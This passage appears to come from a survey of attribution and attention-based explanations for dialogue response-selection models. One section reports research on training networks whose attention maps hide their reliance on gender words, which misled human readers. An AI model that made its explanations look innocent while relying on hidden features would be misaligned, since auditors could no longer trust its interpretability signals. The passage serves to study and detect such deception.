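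Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller number, so integrated gradients attributes the whole change in the function to x₁. The Shapley values are one half each, because the function stays at 0 until both inputs have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

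Ten utterances have 1,024 possible subsets, so scoring every subset is feasible for a single conversation. Individual words have too many subsets for this, so software has to estimate their Shapley values from a sample of the orders in which words can be added. Both approaches also give the model conversations with gaps, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that inputs so unlike the training data may distort the results.

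Two methods adapt Shapley values to ranking. *RankingSHAP* (2024) does so because the usual software explains a single score, whereas a ranker outputs an ordered list. *RankSHAP* (2024) restates the Shapley axioms for ranking tasks. For response selection, v(T) could be the reciprocal rank of the correct response instead of its score. An utterance that always raised all ten candidates' scores by the same amount would then get a value of 0.

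### Why a match needs a number for each pair of words

The methods so far give each word one number, but a matching score depends on how the words of two texts combine. The simplest dual encoder makes this visible. Let it add up the context embeddings aᵢ to get c, add up the response embeddings bⱼ to get r, and use their dot product as the score. Multiplying out the sums gives

cᵀr = (Σᵢ aᵢ)ᵀ(Σⱼ bⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢᵀbⱼ

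The score is exactly the sum of one term per word pair. In the example below, two context words (the rows) and two response words (the columns) each have an embedding of two numbers.

| | drum (2, 0) | before (0, −1) | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| drum (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| lesson (1, 2) | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The total is 4, which is also the dot product of the summed vectors, (3, 2) and (2, −1). Gradient times input for a context word equals its row total, so "lesson" gets 0. This is correct in that deleting "lesson" would leave the score at 4, but it doesn't show that "lesson" matches "drum" in the response and conflicts with "before". If the response didn't contain "before", "lesson" would get an attribution of 2.

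Integrated gradients is even less useful when both texts are blank in the baseline, because in this model it then assigns half the score to the context and half to the response, whatever words they contain.

The table has the same form as SMN's matrix M1, but here the model only adds up the cells, so each cell is that pair's exact contribution.

### BiLRP

Real encoders mix the words before they produce c and r, so the split is no longer automatic. One can restore it in two stages. First, for every entry m of the two vectors, work out how much each word contributed to it: Lₘ(i) for context word i and L′ₘ(j) for response word j. Then combine the contributions:

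R[i, j] = Σₘ Lₘ(i) × L′ₘ(j)

If the contributions to each entry add up to that entry, the numbers for all the pairs add up to the dot product cᵀr. The methods differ in how they carry out the first stage.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) developed BiLRP mainly for images in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the value of an output entry and works backwards. At every layer, each unit passes its share down to the units below it in proportion to how much they contributed to its value. A parameter, γ, gives extra weight to positive connections. With γ at 0, BiLRP reduces to a simpler method, Hessian × Product, which uses gradient times input for the first stage and tends to be noisy in deep networks.

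Eberle and colleagues tested the methods on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, and it learned to do this almost perfectly. Hessian × Product found the matches but added spurious negative contributions, and BiLRP with a γ of 0.09 removed most of these.

The test assumes that the network and the counting rule have the same explanation because they produce the same outputs. LRP does not guarantee this. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks with identical outputs for every input and showed that LRP gives them different attributions.

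*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) extends BiLRP to BERT and related models. The extended method treats attention weights as constants in the backward pass, so a word's relevance score excludes its effect on how much attention another word receives.

In their main test, they trained a BERT model to count the nouns that two sentences share, so the correct map marks only pairs of identical nouns. They then measured the cosine similarity between each method's map and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. BiLRP averaged 0.81, Hessian × Product 0.62, and a map of similarities between BERT's token embeddings 0.67. The embedding map marked identical words of every kind, including those that the model had learned to ignore. A map of embedding similarities can therefore highlight matches that hardly affect the score.

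In a second test, on ordinary sentence pairs, Vasileiou and Eberle rebuilt a sentence by adding its tokens in order of relevance. The sentence's vector approached its final value fastest when the tokens were added in BiLRP's order. This result supports BiLRP's ranking of tokens but does not test individual token pairs.

### Integrated Jacobians for Siamese encoders

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, use integrated gradients for the first stage. (A Siamese encoder is a dual encoder that applies the same network to both texts.) They call the table of averaged gradients for all the output entries an integrated Jacobian. By completeness, the contributions to each entry add up to its difference from the baseline, so the pairs add up to

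(c − c₀)ᵀ(r − r₀) = cᵀr − c₀ᵀr − cᵀr₀ + c₀ᵀr₀

where c₀ and r₀ are the vectors for two blank texts. The total equals the score only if the last three terms cancel out or vanish. Möller and colleagues make them vanish by subtracting the blank text's vector from every vector, and they replace the cosine with a dot product. This changes the model, so they have to fine-tune it. For their best model, the rank correlation between its similarity scores (measured by the cosine) and human ratings fell from 0.876 to 0.859. For a RoBERTa model without earlier training on sentence similarity, it fell from 0.861 to 0.777.

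A score can be attributed to the input words or to the token vectors at a later layer. In the best model, attributions to layer 9 reached an average error of 0.005 in 50 steps, while those to the earliest layers had not converged after 2,500. Most of the readable maps are therefore for later layers, where a vector labelled "drum" already contains information from neighbouring tokens.

At layer 11, 38% of the pairs had negative attributions. In one example, the word "poorly" reverses a sentence's meaning and lowers the similarity score. At the output layer, 95% of the attributions were positive and this effect disappeared, so an attribution map from that layer can omit evidence against a match.

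Möller and colleagues also measured how many token pairs are needed to account for a score. The top 5% (20 of the 400 pairs for two 20-token sentences) added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Their sum sometimes greatly exceeds the score and is sometimes negative, because many smaller contributions offset it. Bringing the standard deviation below 5% took at least 78% of the pairs. A picture of only the few strongest pairs may therefore explain the score poorly, even if each pair's contribution is correct. Nouns and verbs were prominent among the strongest pairs.

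Möller and colleagues describe their attributions as provably correct because they add up to the score. The proof applies only to the total, so it does not show that the attribution for any one word pair predicts the effect of changing those two words. Möller and colleagues also acknowledge that the method identifies relevant pairs without explaining why they are relevant.

A later version from the same group works with any dual encoder without fine-tuning. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) apply it to CLIP, a family of models that score how well a caption fits an image. They report that these models match words to the corresponding objects and penalise mismatches, though this ability varies greatly between kinds of object. Without fine-tuning, the pair attributions add up only to the four-term expression.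 If the full score is 0.80, the two half-blank scores are 0.20 and 0.15, and the score for two blank inputs is 0.10, the pair attributions add up to 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the method to predict where people look in a picture while they listen to a sentence.

BiLRP and integrated Jacobians both require two independent encoders, so they do not apply to a BERT cross-encoder, which has no separate vectors c and r. The four-term expression still makes sense for a cross-encoder, but dividing it among word pairs would require second derivatives of the whole network.

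Even for dual encoders, these methods require considerable computation. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) reports that they need two backward passes for every entry of the output vector, or 1,536 passes for a single context and response if the vector has 768 entries.

### What raised one response above another

A map of g(s, r) explains why a response got a high score, but a chatbot chooses by comparing scores. Contrastive attribution explains the difference between two candidates instead:

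g(s, r₁) − g(s, r₂)

Explaining the difference between two scores requires no new method. Integrated gradients is linear, so subtracting one score's attributions from the other's gives the attributions for the difference, as long as both use the same baseline. Shapley values have the same property.

The table gives invented attributions for the drum conversation. r₁ is "Sure. Have you ever played drum before?", r₂ is "What lessons do you want?", and the baseline is a blank context.

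| Context words | r₁ | r₂ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| lesson | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| drum | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| coaches | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Score with a blank context | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Full score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

"Lesson" would be the darkest word on an ordinary map for either response. It supports both equally, so it doesn't explain why one scores higher. The correct response scores higher because of "drum", which is only the second-darkest word on that response's map and nearly blank on the other's.

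In this example, the model scores the wrong response slightly higher even with a blank context, which no map of the context words would show. A general bias toward technical or frequent responses, like those in the models of Chaudhuri and colleagues and of Li, Li and colleagues, would appear in the blank-context row.

For a dual encoder with a dot product, the score difference is cᵀ(r₁ − r₂), so anything the two response vectors share cancels. The attribution also depends on the competing response. "Drum" might matter even more if that response is about piano lessons, while "lesson" could be decisive if it is a random response from another conversation.

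Yuan and colleagues' explanation implies that the coupon reply outscores the clip reply in the nut conversation because of the first six turns. Contrastive attribution could show how much of the score difference comes from those turns.

### Attribution over the utterances of a dialogue

Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023) applied attribution to whole utterances on a large scale in *Attribution and Alignment*. Their attributions explain the probability that a language model (GPT-2, OPT or DialoGPT) assigns to the words of the next utterance. The procedure could be adapted to explain matching scores instead.

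Molnar and colleagues took samples of ten consecutive utterances from two collections of spoken conversations: 8,705 samples from Switchboard, which consists of telephone conversations on everyday topics, and 2,395 from Map Task, in which one person describes a route to another. The first nine utterances are the context and the tenth is the target. The procedure has four steps:

1. Use DeepLift to attribute the prediction of each target word to every earlier token. DeepLift compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input and passes the differences backwards.
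2. Add up the attributions within each context utterance, over all the target words. Treat the speaker labels and the target itself as separate elements.
3. Divide all the sums by the largest absolute value, so that they lie between −1 and 1.
4. Subtract their mean.

The result is each element's boost relative to the others. Sums of 4, 3 and 2 become 1, 0.75 and 0.5 in the third step and 0.25, 0 and −0.25 in the fourth. The last element's value is negative even though it made the target more likely. A negative value on such a map means less influence than average, and zero means average influence. Long utterances also have an advantage because the second step adds up tokens.

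On Switchboard, fine-tuned models gave more weight to nearby utterances, especially those by the other speaker. The effect was strongest for GPT-2, with a coefficient of −0.009. If this is the change per utterance of distance, the weights of the nearest and farthest context utterances differ by only about 0.07. There was no clear trend on Map Task. The preference for recent utterances seems to depend on the kind of conversation. Similarly, the last utterance mattered more in some response-selection corpora than in others.

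For GPT-2 on Switchboard, utterances that shared whole phrases with the target had higher attributions (a coefficient of 0.277), but those that shared only vocabulary had lower ones (−0.308), which surprised Molnar and colleagues. In the tests with copied and hand-written responses, the matching models often gave higher scores to responses that shared vocabulary with the context. The two findings are compatible because predicting the next words is a different task from choosing among ready-made responses.

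Molnar and colleagues chose DeepLift for its theoretical properties and low computational demands, and note that researchers don't yet know which attribution method is most faithful. They did not repeat the analysis with a second method, so part of the pattern could be specific to DeepLift.

### When attribution methods disagree

Such a check would be worthwhile, because different methods often produce different rankings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of their mathematics, cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. It argues that many of these disagreements are unsurprising, because two methods can be expected to agree only if they explain the same output, use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way.

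The methods agree under simple conditions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies integrated gradients, Shapley values and a simpler gradient method to a linear formula, where all three are mathematically identical. So when two methods disagree despite using the same output and baseline, the model must be doing something other than adding up separate contributions. In the drum example, deleting u2 has no effect, but its Shapley value is 0.29. Both results are correct, and they differ because u3 repeats the clue.

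Faithfulness tests may not settle which attribution map to use. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLift on a network that plans vehicle routes. The methods highlighted different kinds of input, but altering each method's top-rated input changed the network's decision at rates within 0.02 of one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that established measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations differently.

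Some of the instability comes from the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. If "drum" nearly always appears in both u2 and u3, one trained copy of a network may rely on the first occurrence and another on the second. A faithful ranking would then change from copy to copy. Averaging over many copies gives a stable result, but the two occurrences end up tied.

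Opitz and colleagues conclude that no method is guaranteed to be faithful and recommend treating each one as a separate piece of evidence. In their example, attributions, controlled sentence pairs and retrieval tests with negated documents all indicate that text similarity models take too little account of negation. These approaches have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than agreement between two closely related attribution methods.

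## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

If attention weights explain a prediction, changing the weights should change the prediction. Starting in 2019, several groups tested this, mostly on text classifiers. Most of the networks they tested had a single attention layer, so one can trace exactly what the weights do.

### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks on twelve tasks: seven with two classes, four in which the network answers questions about a text, and one in which it decides whether one sentence follows from another. A bidirectional LSTM produces a hidden state hₜ for each word, and attention weights αₜ combine these states into a sum. For two classes, the prediction is

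ŷ = σ(Σₜ αₜ θᵀhₜ)

where θ is a learned vector. Each word supplies one number, θᵀhₜ, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these numbers.

Jain and Wallace first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the effect of deleting it. They used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. A τ of 0.34 means the rankings agree on about 67% of the pairs. The table gives averages, with a range where the classes differ. The last column is for a version without the LSTM, in which each vector depends on only one word.

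| Task | Gradients | Deletion | Gradients, no LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (SST) | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDb) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
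| Inference between two sentences | 0.31–0.33 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.57–0.59 |

With the LSTM, attention agrees only weakly with gradients and deletion. Those two agree better with each other, but Jain and Wallace do not treat either as the truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) finds that explanation methods tend to disagree, so a low τ between two rankings does not show which one is wrong.

They then changed the weights and kept the hidden states fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste". Shuffling the weights among the words at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. A targeted search found weights that highlight "was" instead and produce practically the same prediction. For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as possible but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. Positive diabetes cases were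 an exception, perhaps because a few words in these records are such strong indicators that the prediction changes when those words get less weight.

The formula helps to explain these results. An LSTM can spread the same evidence over neighbouring words, so θᵀhₜ might be 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for three words. The prediction then lies between 0.87 and 0.89 whatever the weights are. If the three numbers were 6, 0 and 0, equal weights would give a prediction of 0.88, but moving all the weight away from the first word would give 0.5.

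### Removing weights in ranked order

Attention weights also rank the inputs, and Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether this ranking identifies the inputs the decision depends on. Their networks classify questions by topic and reviews by rating, into five or ten classes. Some have one weight per word, while others end with one weight per sentence, usually for ten sentences or fewer, similar to weights over the utterances in a dialogue.

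Serrano and Smith set selected attention weights to 0 and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But in the recurrent networks with sentence weights, removing the largest weight left the predicted class unchanged in more than four fifths of the texts on every data set. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry the same signal, as u2 and u3 do in the drum conversation.

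They then removed weights, starting from the top of the ranking, until the predicted class changed. If the ranking is good, this should happen early. They also removed weights in random order and in order of their gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each weight. Attention often did better than the random order, but the gradient order did better still. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

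The encoder made a large difference. Networks with a recurrent encoder often kept their decision until a large part of the attention weights had been removed. Networks that mix each word only with its near neighbours changed their decision sooner, and those without an encoder changed it soonest. In networks without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith therefore call attention a noisy predictor of importance. Attention weights are more informative about words when the vectors they multiply still belong to single words, and Jain and Wallace's last column is consistent with this.

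### Equal weights and borrowed weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the weak correlations convincing but dispute what the alternative weights prove. Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, after detaching the weights from the part of the network that computes them. An IMDb review averages 179 words, so the search could adjust that many weights and had to preserve only one number, the model's output. The trained network might never produce the weights found this way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

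They propose checks that anyone can run on a network with attention. The simplest is to train the network with all attention weights equal. If it performs just as well, the task does not need attention, and a map of the weights can explain little. Another check transfers the LSTM's attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are true.

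| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

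On two sets of news texts, giving every word equal weight lowered the score by less than a point, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those sets as unsuitable for the debate. On the four tasks in the table, the simple network does better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learns itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. They may still not be faithful, because the words that help a simple network may differ from those the LSTM relied on. The LSTM also computed its weights after processing the whole text, so they may give the simple network some of the results of that processing.

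The adversary is an LSTM trained to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. It has far less freedom than a separate search for each text, because it must do this for a whole data set with one set of parameters. It still succeeded to a considerable degree, and on IMDb a version with clearly different weights reached an F1 of 0.906. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants one true explanation from attention, but note that an adversary's weights are usually poor guides for the simple network.

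They also trained the original network eight times from different random starting points. The attention weights changed little on SST but a good deal on diabetes records of the negative class. Very different alternative weights are less remarkable for those records, since ordinary retraining produces some of the same variation.

### Networks trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went further and trained networks to look as if they ignored certain words. They chose words that the task requires, such as "she" and "Mr." for identifying a person's gender, and added a penalty to the training objective:

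R = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention on those words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is about 4.6 when the words receive 99% of the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1%.

The table shows BERT's results in percent. For this test, Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between the chosen words and the other words, so that information about the chosen words could not move to their neighbours. They applied the penalty to the opening marker's attention, averaged over the heads.

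| Task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Attention on the words | Accuracy with the penalty | Attention with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | below 0.001 |
| Gender of a person | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | below 0.001 |
| Film review with an unrelated sentence | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.6 | below 0.001 |
| Outcome of a reference letter | 68.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 | 75.2 | below 0.01 |

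BERT must still use the hidden words in the second and third tasks, because no network without access to them comes near these accuracies. A word with a low attention weight can therefore still determine the prediction.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which simpler networks use words that receive little attention. An LSTM copies the information into the states of neighbouring words before attention applies. When the researchers set the attention on gender words to exactly 0 after training, the LSTM still classified over 99% of the texts correctly. A network that applies attention directly to word embeddings cannot copy information between words. It instead lengthened the vectors of the gender words to make up for their small weights, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when those weights were set to 0.

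Nobody trained the matching models to produce misleading attention weights, and attention was more informative under ordinary training. On the gender task, the LSTM put 96.8% of its attention on the gender words and the embedding network put 99.2%, so their attention maps would have shown the right words. But the experiment does show that a network's accuracy doesn't guarantee that its attention map is reliable, since the penalty changed the map completely and hardly changed the accuracy.

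### The dispute since 2020

Jacovi and Goldberg spell out the different assumptions these experiments make about what a faithful explanation must do. Jain and Wallace expect similar decisions on the same input to have similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary relies more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reach them in the same way. That assumption is doubtful for trained networks, since two copies of a matching model may rely on different occurrences of "drum".

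Because Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness judged by degree, they also object to the habit of refuting explanation methods by counterexample. The early experiments already contain differences of degree, for example between positive and negative diabetes cases and between networks with and without an encoder. Other early work was more favourable to attention. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that Vashishth and colleagues tested several kinds of task and concluded that the weights are interpretable and correlate with measures of importance. (The survey's account needs some caution, as it reverses Jain and Wallace's result into similar weights with different predictions.)

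Several of the critical findings hold for transformers. Brunner and colleagues proved that different weights can produce the same output once an input is long enough. Transformers also mix information between words more than a network with one recurrent layer does, because the mixing continues through every layer. Pruthi and colleagues included BERT in their experiment, and in Abnar and Zuidema's test on DistilBERT, raw attention hardly correlated with gradients. The favourable results are harder to apply to transformers. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested LSTMs, and Serrano and Smith found good rankings in models without an encoder, a condition that the upper layers of a transformer don't meet because every vector there is already a mixture of words.

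Reviews from the past two years mostly treat attention as incomplete evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which the heads with the highest average attention were not the most important. Heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads with lower attention to rare words were essential for unusual inputs. The paper concludes that attention weights cannot establish a cause without an intervention. In image analysis, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) likewise calls raw attention a partial view of the flow of information.

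*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) accepts that attention weights do not directly determine what a token contributes, but argues that they contain useful information and uses them to calculate Shapley values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, rollout and a form of relevance propagation have become the standard attribution methods for transformers. Relevance propagation also passes the score back through the feed-forward networks, which attention maps leave out.

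*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a testable definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a stated set of interventions if it predicts their effects within a stated tolerance and if training prepared the model for the altered inputs. By this definition, an attribution could be faithful for the removal of whole utterances if the matching model was trained on conversations with missing utterances, but it would not count as faithful for the removal of single words unless the training had also included conversations with missing words.

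### Similarity matrices and gates

Jain and Wallace could replace the attention weights because the text could also influence the prediction through the hidden states. In the last-state version of SMN, the later layers receive the text only through M1 and M2, so replacing these matrices would replace all the information those layers receive about the conversation. The objection that a network can bypass its attention weights therefore does not apply to a complete set of these matrices.

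Different matrices can still lead to the same score. In the unzipping conversation, 748 cells shrink to five matching vectors of 50 numbers each, which means many changes to the cells must leave the vectors unchanged. This resembles Jain and Wallace's finding, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies. The cells cannot vary freely, because the embeddings determine every cell of M1. A fair test would change words and let the network recompute the matrices.

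In light of these experiments, M1 has another advantage. Each cell compares two plain embeddings, so information about "drum" cannot end up in the row of a neighbouring word. Training could give "drum" a short vector, which would make its row pale, but the same filters process every row, so larger filter weights that restored its influence would amplify the other words too. M2 and the deeper matrices of DAM lack this protection because their vectors, like an LSTM's states, contain information from other words.

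Unlike an attention weight, an update gate limits how much an utterance can change the hidden state. In SMN, the entries of the hidden state and of the proposed new content all lie between −1 and 1, so an utterance whose gate is 0.01 in every entry can change each entry of the state by at most 0.02. Pruthi and colleagues' embedding network compensated for small attention weights by using longer vectors, but the vectors here cannot grow past these bounds. Later layers could magnify such a small change, though they would also magnify other changes in the same entries.

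A gate map is thus better evidence of which utterances had little influence than of which had much, because the final step may ignore content that an open gate lets in. By the standard of the equal-weights test, there is a stronger case that MSN's selectors explain its predictions than that SMN's gates do, because MSN loses far more accuracy without its selectors than SMN does without its GRU.

### Attention over words and cross-encoder heads

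Among the early experiments, the inference task is the closest to a matching model, because the attention over the words of one sentence depends on the other sentence. Attention correlated with gradients no more strongly on this task than on film reviews. But Jain and Wallace excluded networks in which both texts attend to each other, so their figures do not cover designs like TripleNet or DAM.

In SAN, the results give more reason to trust the word map, whose weights multiply plain embeddings, than the segment map. However, the word map explains the part of the model that matters less for accuracy.

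The attention weights in Li and colleagues' attentive dual encoder span a narrow range, so the model may not need them. If the printed equations are right, equal weights might rank responses almost as well, and shuffling the weights would probably change little. Training the same model with equal weights would settle this. Pruthi and colleagues' results suggest that a penalty like Li and colleagues' could change the attention map without changing which words the model depends on.

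*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention over the sentences of a legal case to explain a model's predictions of which laws are relevant. It argues that the weights are a partial explanation and tests how predictions change when the sentences with the highest weights are removed. The same test would suit the utterance weights in MSN or SMN-dynamic, with randomly chosen utterances removed for comparison.

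Ranking also makes some alternative attention weights harder to find. MSN multiplies the context by the same utterance scores for all ten candidates, so alternative scores would have to preserve the order of all ten responses, rather than just one number, as in a two-class classifier. SAN computes new weights for each candidate, so alternative weights can differ between candidates, which restores much of the freedom that Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised.

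The case against reading attention weights directly is strongest for cross-encoders. Each word's vector mixes in information from other words, much of that vector bypasses attention, and the ranking may not depend on the connections that an attention map shows. A head's map becomes useful evidence once an intervention like Lu and colleagues' has shown that the head matters, but the particular words it highlights still need to be tested.

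### Chosen examples and colour scales

Even a faithful kind of map can mislead when the example is hand-picked. Published maps of matching models usually show one conversation, chosen by the people who built the model, and the model has typically ranked it correctly. Suppose that maps unrelated to the model look sensible in one conversation out of 20. Someone who looks through 50 conversations then has a 92% chance of finding at least one map that looks sensible.

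Leaving out SMN's errors biases the selection further. It fails to rank the correct response first in about 27% of the Ubuntu test contexts. If its maps look just as convincing in those cases, a convincing map is weak evidence that the model understood the conversation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that one should be able to explain wrong predictions just as well as right ones, and that tests which depend on the correct answer favour plausibility over faithfulness.

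Whoever draws the map must also choose a colour scale. A scale fitted to each map separately can exaggerate small differences, as it does with the attentive dual encoder. Shades also can't be compared between maps scaled this way, because black may stand for 0.03 in one conversation and 0.60 in another.

### What readers infer from highlighted words

Pruthi and colleagues tested how people interpret attention maps. Three graduate students read short biographies that an LSTM had labeled "physician" or "surgeon", with darker shading on words that received more attention. They judged whether the person's gender had influenced the prediction for 50 biographies under each of three kinds of attention. They then rated, from 1 to 4, how much the highlighted words determined the predictions overall. All three networks were about 96% accurate, and all relied on gender for that accuracy.

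| Attention shown | "Influenced by gender" | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trained to hide gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

The students completely missed the hidden reliance on gender, and they trusted the deceptive maps from Pruthi and colleagues' method almost as much as the ordinary ones. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to the words that stayed highlighted. Their method left attention on words like "medicine", whereas the adversary usually put nearly all of it on one uninformative word. The students thus rejected only the maps that looked odd, although both kinds hid the reliance on gender.

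Three participants are too few to estimate precisely how often people are misled, even though their answers agreed closely. The 66% figure for the ordinary network may also be inaccurate. Removing gender words lowers accuracy by about three points, but we can't tell from that drop how many individual predictions the words influenced. The students could only infer influence from the shading.

A person who knows the right response will choose words like "nerd" and "friends" in Li and colleagues' dialogue maps, or "unzip" and "rar" in Wu and colleagues', without knowing anything about the network. Jain and Wallace mention a study in which people's choices of important words correlated fairly well with attention weights when those people agreed with each other. This is evidence that the weights look plausible to people, but a network could produce such weights while depending on other words.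 Jacovi and Goldberg cite work in which even experts trusted explanations too readily, so expertise may not help much.

### Checks for a published map

A figure would be much stronger evidence if it showed randomly chosen conversations. Twenty random Ubuntu contexts would include five or six that SMN gets wrong. For each error, the figure should show the maps for the response SMN ranked first and the correct one, because the useful information is in the difference between them.

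All the maps should share one numbered colour scale. If the weights are normalised, multiplying each one by the number of words in its text makes texts of different lengths comparable, because a word with an equal share of the weight then always gets a value of 1. The caption should state any processing done before the map was drawn, such as the softmax that Zhou and colleagues applied to DAM's matrices or the removal of separators from a BERT map.

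An untrained copy of the network is a control for patterns that come from the design alone, since only what the trained network's similarity matrix adds to the copy's can result from learning to match. Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal weights and repeated training runs serve a similar purpose, but a network with random parameters is a more direct comparison for similarity matrices. If every embedding has 200 random entries of either 0.1 or −0.1, a word's dot product with itself is exactly 2, while the dot product of two different words is typically within about 0.14 of zero. "Directory" would therefore stand out wherever it occurs in both texts, although the network has learned nothing. If the real model starts from pretrained embeddings, the control should use them too, because those embeddings may already relate "unzip" to "extract".

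The most important check is whether the highlighted words affect the ranking more than others do. It applies the idea of comprehensiveness, with a comparison that a single score drop lacks:

1. Draw several hundred test contexts at random and fix the number of words to delete, for example three.
2. Delete the three words that the map ranks highest, and record how far the winning response's lead over the runner-up changes.
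3. Restore the context, delete three random words, and repeat this with many random sets.
4. Report how often the highlighted words have the larger effect, together with the sizes of both effects.

Random words are a weak baseline because many of them will be words like "the" and "for". A map that highlighted random nouns would probably beat this baseline without reflecting anything about the model. The comparison should therefore also include random words that match the highlighted ones in part of speech and approximate frequency, and the words that the context shares with the response. If deleting the shared words changes the ranking as much as deleting the highlighted ones, the map is no better than simple word overlap at identifying which words affect the ranking.
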